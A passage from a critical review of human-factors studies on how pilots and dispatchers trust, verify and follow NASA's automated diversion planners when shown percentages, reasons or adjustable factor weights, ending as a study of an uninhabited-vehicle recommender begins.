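After the two scenarios with each display, pilots rated seven statements about trust. Trust rose from Control to Value to Logic. The display had a significant overall effect, but in pairwise comparisons only Logic and Control differed significantly. The experiment therefore shows that trust increased when both the percentage and the reasons were added to the raw data. It does not show that adding the percentage alone increased trust, or that adding reasons to the percentage increased it further.

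| Measure | Effect of the display | Effect of scenario type |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | F = 4.92, p < 0.05; Logic above Control | Not measured separately |
| Rated transparency | F = 1.34, not significant | Not measured separately |
| Agreement on safety (kappa) | F = 4.05, p < 0.05; Logic above Control | Not reported |
| Rank correlation with the planner | F = 1.12, not significant | F = 10.45, p < 0.01; lower with unequal information |
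| Confidence (four ratings) | F = 0.33 to 1.36, not significant | F = 0.0 to 0.89, not significant |
| Workload | F = 1.63, not significant | F = 3.76, p = 0.079 |

*F compares the variation between conditions with the remaining variation in the data, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a difference. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05.*

Pilots' responses to two individual statements also differed significantly between Logic and Control. With Logic, pilots were more comfortable relying on the planner's recommendations in future, and more of them wanted it for a very hard task. They were also more willing to follow its top recommendation without hesitation, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The order in which pilots used the displays made no significant difference, which is some evidence that trust did not rise simply with practice.

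Pilots' trust in the planner is hard to interpret for the Control display, which showed them a shuffled list, some proposed paths and public weather data, but none of the planner's assessments. Trust might rise from that baseline because the explanation was good, or because pilots could now see an assessment to evaluate. A fairer baseline would have kept the planner's normal ranked list and removed only the percentage and the reasons.

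Pilots' ratings of the statement "The ELP was transparent" (ELP is the planner's abbreviation) changed in the expected direction, but not significantly. Ho and colleagues think they should have asked at the end, when pilots had seen all three displays and could compare them. The ratings did correlate with trust (r = 0.48, p < 0.01). With only 12 pilots, a correlation of that size would not be significant at this level, so the analysis probably treated each pilot's three ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence. Pilots also rated transparency and trust on the same questionnaire, and those who rated one item generously may have done the same for the others.

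Pilots reported high confidence in their safety ratings, their best choice, their worst choice, and the appropriateness of the planner's options. Neither the display nor the scenario type significantly affected any of these four confidence scores. Confidence in the planner's options did not fall noticeably even when the planner lacked relevant information. Pilots could have felt this confidence without being complacent, because all five options could be reasonable places to land even if they were in the wrong order for a sick passenger. Ho and colleagues attribute the similar scores mainly to the pilots' experience, which likely led them to trust their own judgement with any display.

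Workload was lowest with Value, but the difference was not significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots who saw only the percentage may have relied on it and examined the other data less. If so, showing only the percentage would risk over-reliance, but the rankings don't support this explanation.

### Agreement, and who agreed with whom

Pilots agreed with the planner about safety more often with the Logic display than with Control, but agreement was still modest. The average kappa stayed below 0.4 with every display (1 is perfect agreement). This is surprising because Value and Logic showed the planner's category in colour, so the pilots could have copied it. Many used their own standard instead. Some judged a runway by whether they personally could land there, and the pilots as a group were less cautious than the planner.

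Ho and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to bias and to pilots who struggled to follow the instructions. The planner could also have been too cautious. The slides included no simulated landing that could show whose assessment was right, so a higher kappa shows that pilots agreed more with the planner, but not that they judged the danger more accurately.

The rankings come closer to an actual diversion decision. Averaged over the two scenario types, the correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's was 0.34 with Control, 0.47 with Value and 0.58 with Logic, but these differences were not significant. The correlation differed more between scenario types, at 0.67 with equal information and 0.26 with unequal information. That difference was significant, but the test appears to have counted each pilot three times, once per display.

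These correlations need some care. With five options, Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure of rank correlation, is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

where d is the difference between the pilot's rank and the planner's rank for each runway. Suppose a pilot accepts the planner's order completely, except that he moves its last choice to the top because that airport has the only good hospital. One runway moves four places and the other four move one place each, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is zero. He has followed the planner on everything it assessed, and the statistic shows no agreement at all. Conversely, a pilot who swaps only the top two runways scores 0.9, although he would fly to a different one. Ho and colleagues report the correlations for whole rankings but not how often a pilot's first choice matched the planner's.

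Ho and colleagues also compared each pilot's ranking with what they called a subject-matter-expert ranking. They created it by pooling the 12 pilots' own rankings for each scenario, not by consulting a separate panel of experts. Each pilot's answers are therefore part of the consensus they were compared with, which raises the correlations somewhat.

| Average rank correlation | Control | Value | Logic |
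|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, equal information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, unequal information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled pilots, equal information | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| With the pooled pilots, unequal information | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When information was equal, pilots' rankings correlated more closely with the planner's if the percentage was shown, and adding the reasons did not raise the correlation further. When information was unequal, the correlation was about the same in Control and Value but higher in Logic. Pilots using Logic also agreed less with the other pilots. The reasons may have pulled some pilots toward the planner in the scenarios where its ranking left out something important.

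Ho and colleagues suggest that the Logic display may have been too convincing, leading pilots to agree when they should have disagreed. If so, the number in the Value display helped pilots distinguish complete from incomplete advice better than the reasons in the Logic display did. The correlation differed between equal and unequal scenarios by about 0.6 with the Value display and about 0.3 with each of the other displays.

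The evidence for this is weak. The effect of the display fell short of significance with equal information (F = 2.99, p ≈ 0.07) and was far from significant with unequal information (F = 0.73). The displays also did not differ significantly in the comparison with the pooled ranking. Each pilot saw a given scenario with only one display, so the averages compare different pilots on different mixtures of scenarios, and a medical emergency may require a much larger departure from the planner's order than a broken windshield. In interviews, pilots also differed in how much they valued the extra information, which could lower agreement among them even without over-trust.

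The study had no independent best ranking, so it cannot show how far the pilots should have departed from the planner's. Even in the Control condition, where the pilots saw no recommendation, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.20 with the planner's in the unequal scenarios. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects different priorities rather than deliberate rejection of advice.

### What the pilots liked

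At the end, all 12 pilots chose Logic as the most useful display. One said it helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed, which is stronger support for showing reasons than a general preference for them. But Logic included everything in the other two displays, and pilots had no deadline, so viewing the extra material took only a few clicks. When pilots rated individual items, they gave the percentage and the reasons about the same importance as weather on the route and the difficulty of the landing.

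The pilots wanted the percentages on the main list, so they wouldn't have to open five pages to compare them, and they wanted the list in ranked order. They also asked for a clearer statement of the main reason for the planner's choice. In the reasons, they wanted to read that the weather was "at minimums" rather than that visibility was unsafe. "At minimums" refers to a published limit that a pilot can look up and compare with the latest weather report, while "unsafe" gives only the planner's assessment.

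Pilots also thought the planner should give more weight to thunderstorms, distance, maintenance problems and aircraft performance. Neither display let them see how much each factor counted or try a different weighting. A pilot who considered distance more important had to adjust the ranking mentally.

### How far the result carries

Lyons, Koltai and colleagues presented the experiment to a wider readership in 2016 in *Engineering Trust in Complex Automated Systems*. The original study concludes that a system should explain the logic behind its recommendations. The trust scores and the pilots' preferences are consistent with this, but the design cannot separate the effect of the logic from that of the percentage, because no pilot saw the logic without the percentage. A fourth display with the logic alone would have shown whether it was enough by itself, and whether the percentage changed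 how pilots interpreted it.

*Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information* describes another experiment, in which pilots quickly judged emergency flight plans presented in several formats. Some formats stated the rationale for critical actions, and some emphasized which actions had to happen in a particular order. Including the rationale improved some aspects of the pilots' reasoning about the plans. This separately supports the idea that reasons can help with judgement as well as trust, although a rationale for steps in a flight plan differs from a reason for ranking one runway above another.

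The sample also limits the findings, because 12 pilots are enough to detect a large difference but leave wide uncertainty about a moderate one. All 12 had taken part in earlier NASA studies and may have been more comfortable with experimental aids than pilots in general. Of roughly a dozen tests of the display's effect on these measures, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither would stay significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Trust was the study's main question, so the trust result deserves more weight than a difference found among many comparisons.

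Ho and colleagues are also unclear about which scenarios each pilot saw with each display. They describe a fully within-subject design, which would give every pilot one equal and one unequal scenario with each display, but elsewhere they say that a pilot might receive two scenarios of the same type. If that happened often, some of the apparent effect of a display could be due to the scenarios paired with it.

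Pilots ranked runways on paper, spoke their thoughts aloud to a researcher and took as long as they reasonably needed. They had no aircraft to fly and no dispatcher or air traffic controller to consult. Pilots are most likely to read an explanation under these conditions, which makes them useful for testing whether pilots understand and value it. The conditions are much less useful for studying reliance when reading the reasons takes time away from flying.

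## Pilots diverting six aircraft under time pressure: the 2016 NASA simulation

In the 2016 simulation, pilots used much the same displays but had far less time to read them. Each pilot sat at a simulated ground station at NASA's Ames Research Center and had to find a diversion runway for each of six airliners. Software logged each request for information, so Sadler and colleagues could compare pilots' stated trust in the planner with how they treated its advice.

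### The ground station and its planner

The study was part of NASA's research on Reduced Crew Operations, in which airliners would fly with fewer pilots on board and more support from the ground. A "super dispatcher" on the ground would combine the work of an airline dispatcher, who plans and follows flights, with that of a first officer. This job does not exist yet, so Sadler and colleagues gave the role to 12 airline pilots, eight captains and four first officers. All but one had more than 10,000 flying hours. The pilots made every diversion decision alone, whereas a real ground operator would coordinate with the crew and air traffic control.

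The station's recommendations came from the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which incorporates the risk calculation of the Emergency Landing Planner, an older cockpit aid. The newer program runs on the ground, handles many aircraft over a much wider area, and mainly deals with weather diversions, medical emergencies and less critical system failures (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017, *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*).

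In the simulation, the planner assessed runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft and showed its top choice, with a route, in a pop-up window. The pilot could ask for the same assessment of any other runway. A map showed storms, turbulence, airports and the position, altitude and speed of the aircraft. Pilots opened an airport's weather broadcast from a menu and looked up its approach charts, which give the lowest cloud ceiling and visibility at which a crew may land. They could therefore inspect the data behind a recommendation whichever explanation they saw.

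The Baseline display gave the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. As in 2014, the Value display added the percentage, and the Logic display added both the percentage and reasons, which here were statements about the route, the approach and the landing. Unlike the 2014 Control display, Baseline always included a recommendation, so any difference between displays is due to the explanation and not to whether pilots received a recommendation.

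### Thirty-six diversions per pilot

Each pilot worked through six scenarios set in and around Colorado, two in a row with each display. In every scenario, the best runway had a success probability between 0.8 and 1.0 for three of the aircraft and between 0.4 and 0.65 for the other three. Sadler and colleagues call the first group low-risk and the second high-risk, referring to the available landing rather than the condition of the aircraft.

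Each of the 12 pilots made six diversions with each combination of three displays and two risk levels, for a total of 432 decisions. Sadler and colleagues used all six possible orders of the displays, with two pilots per order, and paired every scenario with every display four times. This pairing prevented any display from having easier scenarios than the others, which may have happened in the 2014 study. They also told the pilots the order in which to reroute the aircraft, and varied it so that high-risk aircraft did not always come first or last.

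For each combination, Sadler and colleagues calculated the share of the six diversions in which a pilot checked the data, looked at other airports or followed the advice. Because many of these shares were 100%, the researchers used rank-based tests rather than tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution. Rank-based tests deal with one factor at a time, so the evidence that a display's effect depended on risk comes from running them separately for low-risk and high-risk aircraft.

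### Trust ratings and the order of the displays

Pilots trusted Logic most and Baseline least, and the display had a significant overall effect on trust (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). The pilots rated trust on the seven-statement questionnaire from the 2014 study, so the finding holds for pilots working under time pressure as well as for pilots ranking runways on paper. Sadler and colleagues did not report comparisons between pairs of displays, so the result does not establish that adding reasons raised trust more than the percentage alone.

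Lyons and colleagues analyse trust more fully in their companion chapter, where they report 13 pilots instead of 12. Their statistics fit 13, but they describe the group as two-thirds captains, one-third first officers and 75% familiar with the area, proportions that fit 12 pilots but not 13. One pilot may have supplied trust ratings but no usable log, although neither publication explains the difference. The trust and behavioural results may therefore come from slightly different groups.

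The chapter also reports that the order in which pilots used the displays affected how their trust changed over time (F(5, 7) = 12.44, p < 0.05). The six orders did not differ significantly in average trust, and trust did not rise or fall significantly overall from the first pair of scenarios to the last. Pilots trusted Baseline less when it followed Value or Logic. Unlike pilots who began with Baseline, those who had just used a fuller display could compare the two and would notice what was missing.

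Part of this interaction is the display effect itself, because pilots in different orders had different displays at each point. The low scores for Baseline when it came late suggest that the ratings also partly reflect a comparison with the displays pilots had already used. An operator who works with only one display for years might rate it quite differently. But each order had only two or three pilots, so the details of the pattern could easily be due to chance.

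### Verifying a recommendation and exploring alternatives

Sadler and colleagues counted pilots as verifying a recommendation when they checked the recommended airport's weather broadcast or approach chart, and as exploring when they asked the planner about another airport or opened that airport's weather broadcast.

Suppose the planner recommends a runway and gives it a 55% chance of success because of a strong crosswind. The pilot can verify this by checking whether the crosswind is as strong as the planner assumed, and she can explore by checking whether another runway would be better. She can explore without questioning the 55%, and may then rely on the planner for the second runway's figure too.

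| Share of diversions in which the pilot… | Aircraft | Baseline | Value or Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified the recommendation | Low risk | 62% | 28–34% |
| verified the recommendation | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| explored other airports | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| explored other airports | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

The display had a significant effect on how often pilots verified recommendations (p = 0.015). Pilots also verified high-risk recommendations slightly more often than low-risk ones (49% versus 43%), but this difference was not significant. Sadler and colleagues nevertheless list it among the key results in their abstract.

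For low-risk aircraft, exploration fell from 74% with Baseline to 38% with Value and 37% with Logic (p = 0.018). For high-risk aircraft, it was 73%, 76% and 78% respectively, and the display had no significant effect. Across all aircraft, risk significantly affected exploration (p = 0.006), but the display did not.

In a scenario with three aircraft of each kind, these rates mean that a pilot looked at alternatives for about 4.4 aircraft with Baseline and about 3.4 with Value or Logic. The number of recommendations verified fell from about 3.8 with Baseline to a little over two with Value or Logic. Low-risk aircraft accounted for most of the drop in verification and all of the drop in looking at alternatives.

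With Baseline, pilots explored and verified at almost the same rate for aircraft the planner had calculated to be high-risk and low-risk, even though they had the storm map and could open the weather broadcasts. When they could see the percentage, they explored about twice as often for high-risk aircraft as for low-risk ones. This is the clearest sign in the data that an explanation helped pilots divide their attention, and the percentage alone was enough to produce this effect.

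Some pilots may also have searched harder than the situation required because they mistook the number, which gave the risk of a go-around, for the risk of a crash. Sadler and colleagues did not test how pilots understood the number, but Lachter and colleagues later reported that pilots found the planner's numeric output misleading, and NASA changed the display to descriptions in English.

### More trust with reasons, but the same checking

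Although pilots reported more trust with Logic than with Value, they did not check less with it. Exploration differed between the two displays by one or two percentage points, and verification by at most six. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in pilots' decisions to verify the risk estimate or look for better options.

That conclusion is reasonable as a description of these 12 pilots, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The reasons may also have had two opposite effects. A pilot who reads that the crosswind is near the limit has less need to verify the recommendation, because she already has information she would otherwise have had to look up. But verification is also easier, because she has a specific claim to check. If some pilots responded in one way and some in the other, the average would hardly change.

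Alternatively, the pilots may not have read the reasons. The log recorded requests for weather, charts and assessments, but not whether pilots read text already on the screen. A pilot with five more aircraft waiting can read "55%" at a glance, but three statements about the flight take longer. Pilots answered the questionnaire after the two scenarios, when they could reflect on having had the reasons available. People can value an explanation they seldom use, which would raise trust ratings without changing how pilots handled each aircraft.

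Lee and See's account of trust allows for this gap, since they hold that an attitude leads to behaviour only when circumstances permit. A designer choosing between the Logic and Value displays by trust ratings would pick Logic, but one who wanted to reduce pilots' checking would find little difference between them and might choose whichever takes less screen space.

### Why pilots kept looking for a better runway

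Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimate but not that its recommended runway was the best. They suggest, after the fact, that a low risk let pilots accept the recommendation and move on, while a high risk made them feel they had to look for something better.

If the recommended runway has a 90% chance of success, an alternative can improve on that by at most ten percentage points, whereas at 50% it could add up to fifty. A pilot who fully believes both figures has much more to gain from searching in the second case, so exploring more doesn't necessarily mean she distrusts the estimate.

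She would have nothing to gain if she were also sure that the planner had compared every runway and ranked them correctly, but neither explanation gave her grounds for that confidence. The percentage and the reasons described the recommended runway without comparing it with the runner-up. To see why the planner preferred one runway to another, a pilot had to request assessments one at a time and compare them herself. A weighted sum can be split into differences between two options, as in the invented medical diversion, and showing those differences would have given her the reason directly.

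The interviews support the same conclusion. One pilot proposed a method for choosing diversions that was effectively the one the planner already used. He had worked with its recommendations, percentages and reasons without learning how it chose. Sadler and colleagues take his remark as evidence that the display should do more to explain the planner's decision model. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, also acknowledge that the early planner revealed little about how it evaluated and weighted its factors. NASA later added a table that compares airports factor by factor.

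### Agreement, and a claim the test does not support

Pilots usually chose the recommended runway. Agreement with the recommendation ranged from 79% to 95% for low-risk aircraft and from 73% to 86% for high-risk ones, a significant difference (p = 0.046). The percentages and the later discussion show that agreement decreased with risk, although one sentence in the results states that it increased.

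The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of explanations. Sadler and colleagues write in the abstract that pilots' agreement with the advice rose with transparency, and in the conclusion that transparency played a significant role in it. But they found no significant effect of the display on agreement (p > 0.10). Someone who read only the abstract would wrongly conclude that the study had shown fuller explanations made pilots follow the advice more often.

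The effect may have been real but hard to detect. Most pilots already followed most of the advice, so agreement had little room to rise. With Baseline, pilots appear to have followed 79% of recommendations for both low-risk and high-risk aircraft, and agreement seems to have dropped for high-risk aircraft only with Value and Logic. If so, showing the risk raised agreement for low-risk aircraft and had a smaller or opposite effect for high-risk aircraft. An average over both would hide this difference, and the rank-based tests could not be used to test for it directly.

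Sadler and colleagues also give the number of pilots who followed every recommendation they received.

| Pilots who always agreed (of 12) | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| High-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Only two pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they had the reasons, compared with six when they had only the percentage. Perhaps a stated problem, such as a low ceiling, made pilots readier to overrule the planner than a poor percentage did. That would be the opposite of the pattern in 2014, when pilots' rankings seemed to move toward the planner's with Logic in cases where the planner lacked information. But the difference between six and two is too small to be strong evidence. Even if only four pilots changed, all in the same direction, a standard test would give p = 0.125.

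### Best according to the planner

These agreement rates don't measure appropriate reliance, because the simulation contained no advice that its designers counted as wrong. The planner's risk algorithm never rated another option above the one the planner recommended, so a pilot who accepted every recommendation without checking it would have made no mistakes by that standard.

The algorithm is a doubtful standard, however, because Meuleau and colleagues meant the original calculation only as a rough guide. Slightly different assumptions could easily reverse the order of two runways with similar scores.

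The pilots also cared about things outside the planner's calculation. When Sadler and colleagues asked what mattered most in a real emergency diversion, the leading answers were the distance to the airport and whether it had services and facilities for the pilot's airline. They list distance among the planner's main inputs, but not airline services. Two experts who tried the scenarios before the study wanted to give some factors, including airport facilities, more weight depending on the situation. A pilot who rejected the top-ranked runway for one with her airline's mechanics may have made a good decision, but it would be logged only as disagreement.

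Sadler and colleagues report no landing outcomes and no independent expert ranking, either of which could have shown when pilots were right not to follow the advice.

### Saved effort or complacency

The fall in verification has two plausible readings, and they lead to opposite judgements of the explanations.

On the favourable reading, the pilots avoided unnecessary work. With Baseline they had to open the weather and the charts to judge the risk at all, so much of what was logged as verification may have been ordinary information-gathering. The percentage summarised that information. The pilots' most common complaint was having to go through too many menus, and they wanted the station to display the weather and charts automatically. Under time pressure, it makes sense to skip those menus for an aircraft with a 90% chance of landing and spend the time on one with a 50% chance.

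van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, offer some support for this reading. They reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend toward better awareness and performance, without added workload, when people respond to an automated agent's proposals. They discuss the possibility that transparency is a "free lunch", meaning that it reduces the dangers of automation without giving up the benefits.

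The concern is that people become less likely to notice critical information as automation becomes more reliable. On this less favourable reading, the percentage made pilots complacent. The planner computed it from the same weather reports that pilots would have checked, so a high percentage was no evidence that those reports were current or correct. If the planner had used an old report, the percentage would have been wrong but looked just as exact. The verification rate also fell for high-risk aircraft, where an error could matter most, from 65% to 41–44%. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five earlier experiments and found that explaining an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that in some of them further information made it worse.

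Whether a lower rate of checking is complacent depends on how much checking was warranted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model calculates the optimal way to divide attention among the tasks and assigns a penalty to how people actually divide it. Sadler and colleagues had no such benchmark.

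An invented example shows what they would have needed. Suppose pilots receive 300 low-risk recommendations, and three of these rest on an outdated weather report that any pilot who opened the current broadcast would catch. At the Baseline rate of 62%, pilots make 186 checks and can expect to miss 1.1 of the three errors. At 31%, the middle of the range for Value and Logic, they make 93 checks and miss 2.1. They have saved 93 checks at the price of roughly one more missed error. In general, skipping a check is worthwhile if

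*e* × *L* < *c*

where *e* is the chance that the recommendation contains an error the check would reveal, *L* is the harm from missing it, and *c* is the cost of the check, including the attention it takes from other aircraft. With a rare error and five aircraft waiting, skipping may be sensible. With unreliable weather data, it may be reckless.

Sadler and colleagues report none of these three quantities. They describe no planted errors, and they give neither decision times nor workload, so it is unclear how much effort the pilots saved. A follow-up could give the planner an outdated weather report for one or two of the six aircraft and record which pilots noticed. It might also reveal a difference between the two formats, which this study did not find. A pilot who read "visibility three miles" in the planner's reasons and then heard one mile in the broadcast would know at once that something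 was wrong, whereas a pilot who had only the percentage would have to work out what visibility the planner had assumed.

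## Dispatchers shown the factors and given control of the weights: the 2017 NASA study

By 2017, NASA had redesigned the diversion planner's display at its experimental ground station. Operators could now compare airports factor by factor and change how much each factor counted towards the ranking.

Users of earlier versions had found the planner's priorities hard to follow. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, questioned 35 airline pilots who had used the planner from the ground to help a captain flying alone. In 27% of trials, the pilots apparently did not understand why the planner had ranked its top choice first. One complained that it gave no reason for passing over the closest airport. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, describe a later version that let operators adjust the weights. One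 operator still could not tell whether the planner was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

### Cheyenne ahead of Denver

The new display was a table with a column for each recommended airport and a row for each factor. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues show it with rows for risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, airline services and medical care. The table replaced the planner's internal scores with words and units that operators already use, such as nautical miles and pounds of fuel. Sliders above the table, each running from "min" to "max", showed the weights.

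Operators called one of 13 "plays", each a plan for one kind of event. The planner started with preset weights for that event, so operators did not have to set six weights from scratch in an emergency.

Brandt and colleagues illustrate this with a medical emergency, for which the preset weights favour medical facilities and arrival time. The planner recommended Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the airport. An operator who thought distance or arrival time mattered more could move those sliders and run the search again. The planner in the 2014 study did not factor in hospitals, so pilots had to consider them themselves.

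When factors are shown in natural units, an operator can check "three miles" on a map, but she cannot work out how many points that distance is worth or how much of Cheyenne's lead comes from its hospital. She sees the weights and the raw facts but not the scores that connect them, so she cannot recalculate the total.

Showing both factors in minutes does let the dispatcher compare total times to treatment, which the separate weights obscure. The total matters to the patient, and it depends on both the flight and the ambulance ride. If Denver is six minutes closer by air but its trauma centre is twelve minutes farther by road, the patient reaches a surgeon six minutes sooner through Cheyenne. The dispatcher can see this without deciding how much either factor should count.

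### Finding the point where the ranking flips

The invented choice between airports A and B shows what an operator can learn by moving a weight. A led by 0.79 to 0.75 only because of medical care, which had a weight of 0.3. Call that weight *m*, and let landing safety and distance share the rest in their original ratio of 5 to 2. A's lead is then

0.5*m* − (1 − *m*)(5/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.3)

The first term is A's advantage in medical care, and the second is B's advantage in safety and distance. The two are equal when *m* is 11/46, or about 0.24, and B ranks higher when *m* is below that.

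An operator may not know whether medical care should have a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, but if she knows the flip point, she only has to decide whether the weight should be above or below 0.24. If the passenger may be having a heart attack, it should probably be above, and A remains the recommendation. If he has broken a wrist, it should probably be below, and the recommendation changes.

The other two weights also have flip points. In each row of the table, one weight changes and the other two keep their original ratio.

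| Weight changed | Starting value | B overtakes A when the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 0.30 | below 0.24 |
| Distance | 0.20 | above 0.29 |
| Landing safety | 0.50 | above 0.64 |

These changes are modest, so two sensible captains could easily choose differently. If B ranked first only when distance had a weight of 0.8, a captain would need an unusual reason to prefer it.

The flip points also depend on the scores. If the hospital near A deserved a score of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the flip point for medical care would rise to about 0.34. An operator who concentrated on the sliders could miss this.

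At NASA's station, operators could look for a flip point by moving a slider and rerunning the search until the top airport changed. Battiste and colleagues call this "what if exploration". Pilots who later used the sliders asked for clearer labels on the scale. An operator would need these to interpret the slider position at which the ranking changed.

### Six operators, with and without the new features

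Brandt and colleagues tested the design with four dispatchers, who had a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new features and one without, in counterbalanced order. Participants tracked up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions per scenario, for reasons such as bad weather, an open cargo door or a critically ill passenger.

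In both conditions, operators called a play and received a ranked list of airports. According to Brandt and colleagues, a window on the map also displayed reasoning statements about the selected airport in both conditions. If so, the study added value-based information to a logic-based explanation, reversing the order used in the 2014 and 2016 studies. But Strybel and colleagues, who analysed behaviour in the same simulation, describe the reasoning as appearing only in the condition with the new features. On their account, operators gained the reasons, factors and weights together.

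On either account, the new features included not only explanations but also an electronic checklist for each play, which divided the tasks between the operator and the automation. Without the features, operators used a paper checklist. Greater confidence could therefore come from the table, the sliders, or having the right checklist on the screen.

| Average rating out of 9 | With new features | Without | p |
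|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that their own diversions were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |
| Confidence that the planner's recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
| The planner's recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard task with little time | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |

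Only the dispatchers' confidence in their own diversions rose significantly, by about 1.5 points on average. Their confidence in the planner's recommendations rose by nearly as much, about 1.3 points, so the results don't show that the features affected the two kinds of confidence differently.

Participants' willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation hardly changed. This is not necessarily a failure, since an operator who has just seen the top airport change when a slider moved has good reason to hesitate. All six participants preferred the new version when asked to compare the two, although one said that the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

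### More time on each diversion

Strybel and colleagues found that operators took longer with the new features, averaging 101 seconds per flight-plan change, against 64 seconds without them (p = 0.026). Cameras on the displays recorded where operators were looking. With the features, operators spent about 26 more seconds per change looking at the planner, 17 more at the traffic map and 6 fewer at other displays, such as flight instruments and charts.

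Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the extra time. When operators didn't move the sliders, they still looked at the planner for 42 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds without the features (p = 0.08). They may have been reading the table, the checklist or both.

Strybel and colleagues treat time on the other displays as a possible sign that operators were verifying the recommendation. That time fell from 15.5 to 9.6 seconds (p = 0.06), as verification did in 2016. But the map window included the airport's weather broadcast, so some checking may have moved there. Participants told Brandt and colleagues that they had consulted the broadcast in both conditions.

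Average workload ratings during the scenarios were lower with the new features, even though each diversion took longer. The extra 37 seconds might be worthwhile if it led to a better airport, but less so if there were a fire on board. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but they report no measure of diversion quality. Shively (2017) is similarly cautious in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a summary for a NATO working group, and claims only "potential advantages and disadvantages".

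### Understanding the planner or steering it

Control over the weights could help operators understand the planner, or it could help them get the recommendation they already wanted. Participants' comments offer some support for the first possibility, with one saying the display "gave me the ability to see why". However, Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not always understand the goal of a play. The preset weights depend on that goal, so an operator who misunderstands it would struggle to judge whether the weights suit the situation. Neither publication reports testing whether operators could predict the planner's next recommendation.

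The record of slider use is more informative than the comments. Five of the six participants changed the weight on distance for a lavatory fire. Two changed the weight on distance or arrival time for bad weather at the destination. Only one changed any weights for a medical emergency, and only one did for a fire in the wheel well.

The operators' near-agreement on the lavatory fire suggests that the preset was poor for that event and that they recognised the problem. If they had simply preferred short flights, they would probably have moved the same slider in the other emergencies too, but most of them left the medical preset alone, although it ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer.

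Still, every adjustment that Strybel and colleagues list involved distance or arrival time, and none involved risk, fuel, services or medical care. Pilots in both earlier studies had also stressed distance. Operators may therefore have used the sliders to make the tool recommend the nearby airport they would have chosen anyway. Both explanations can be true of the lavatory fire, since choosing the nearest airport is a sensible response to a fire even when it is also a habit. Strybel and colleagues do not report which way operators moved the sliders or whether doing so changed the top airport. That information would help to distinguish the two explanations.

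Steering becomes a problem when an operator mistakes the adjusted ranking for independent support. In a weighted sum, any airport that is best on one factor will come first if that factor has enough weight. A captain who wants airport B can raise the weight on distance to 0.3, and the planner will recommend B. She has learned that her choice follows from her priorities, but she has no new evidence that those priorities are right. A log would still record her as agreeing with the planner. Showing the preset ranking beside the adjusted one would at least remind her how much she had changed it.

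An experiment on a different task suggests that seeing the underlying data can reduce deference to an aid. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), 180 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, using an aid that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. One group saw data on the weather, navigation and entry angle, another read a one-sentence explanation of the advice, and others had both or neither.

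Participants with any of this help made the right decision about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with none. Participants performed similarly with the data and with the explanation, but those who had only the explanation changed their answers to match the aid's slightly more often. These results give some support for showing operators the facts behind a ranking as well as the reasons. They support NASA's particular table less strongly, because the Mars data included the weather conditions in which the aid failed, and two of the four groups came from earlier experiments. Participants also had no weights to adjust, so the results provide little evidence about giving operators control.

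NASA later put the table, sliders and checklists on a tablet in a flight simulator, where 12 airline pilots each flew three emergencies with the features and three without. The pilots significantly preferred having them, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in ratings of trust, workload or situation awareness. They nevertheless claim in their abstract that the features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. They report no comparison of trust in good and bad recommendations, so their results do not support this claim.

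## Choosing uninhabited vehicles with reasons, confidence numbers or no advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia built wrong advice into a military-style task to find out whether an explanation helps people reject bad recommendations, which NASA's diversion studies could not show. Their participants, mostly students, choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each mission, with help from an aid called the Recommender. The researchers decide beforehand which vehicle is better and when the aid will be wrong, so they can score hits and correct rejections separately over a hundred or more missions per person.

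### How the aid gets a mission wrong

Each vehicle has scores on three weighted capabilities (travel time, discoverability and fuel use), and lower scores are better. A map shows four environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, and a factor changes a vehicle's score only if its symbol lies on that vehicle's path.

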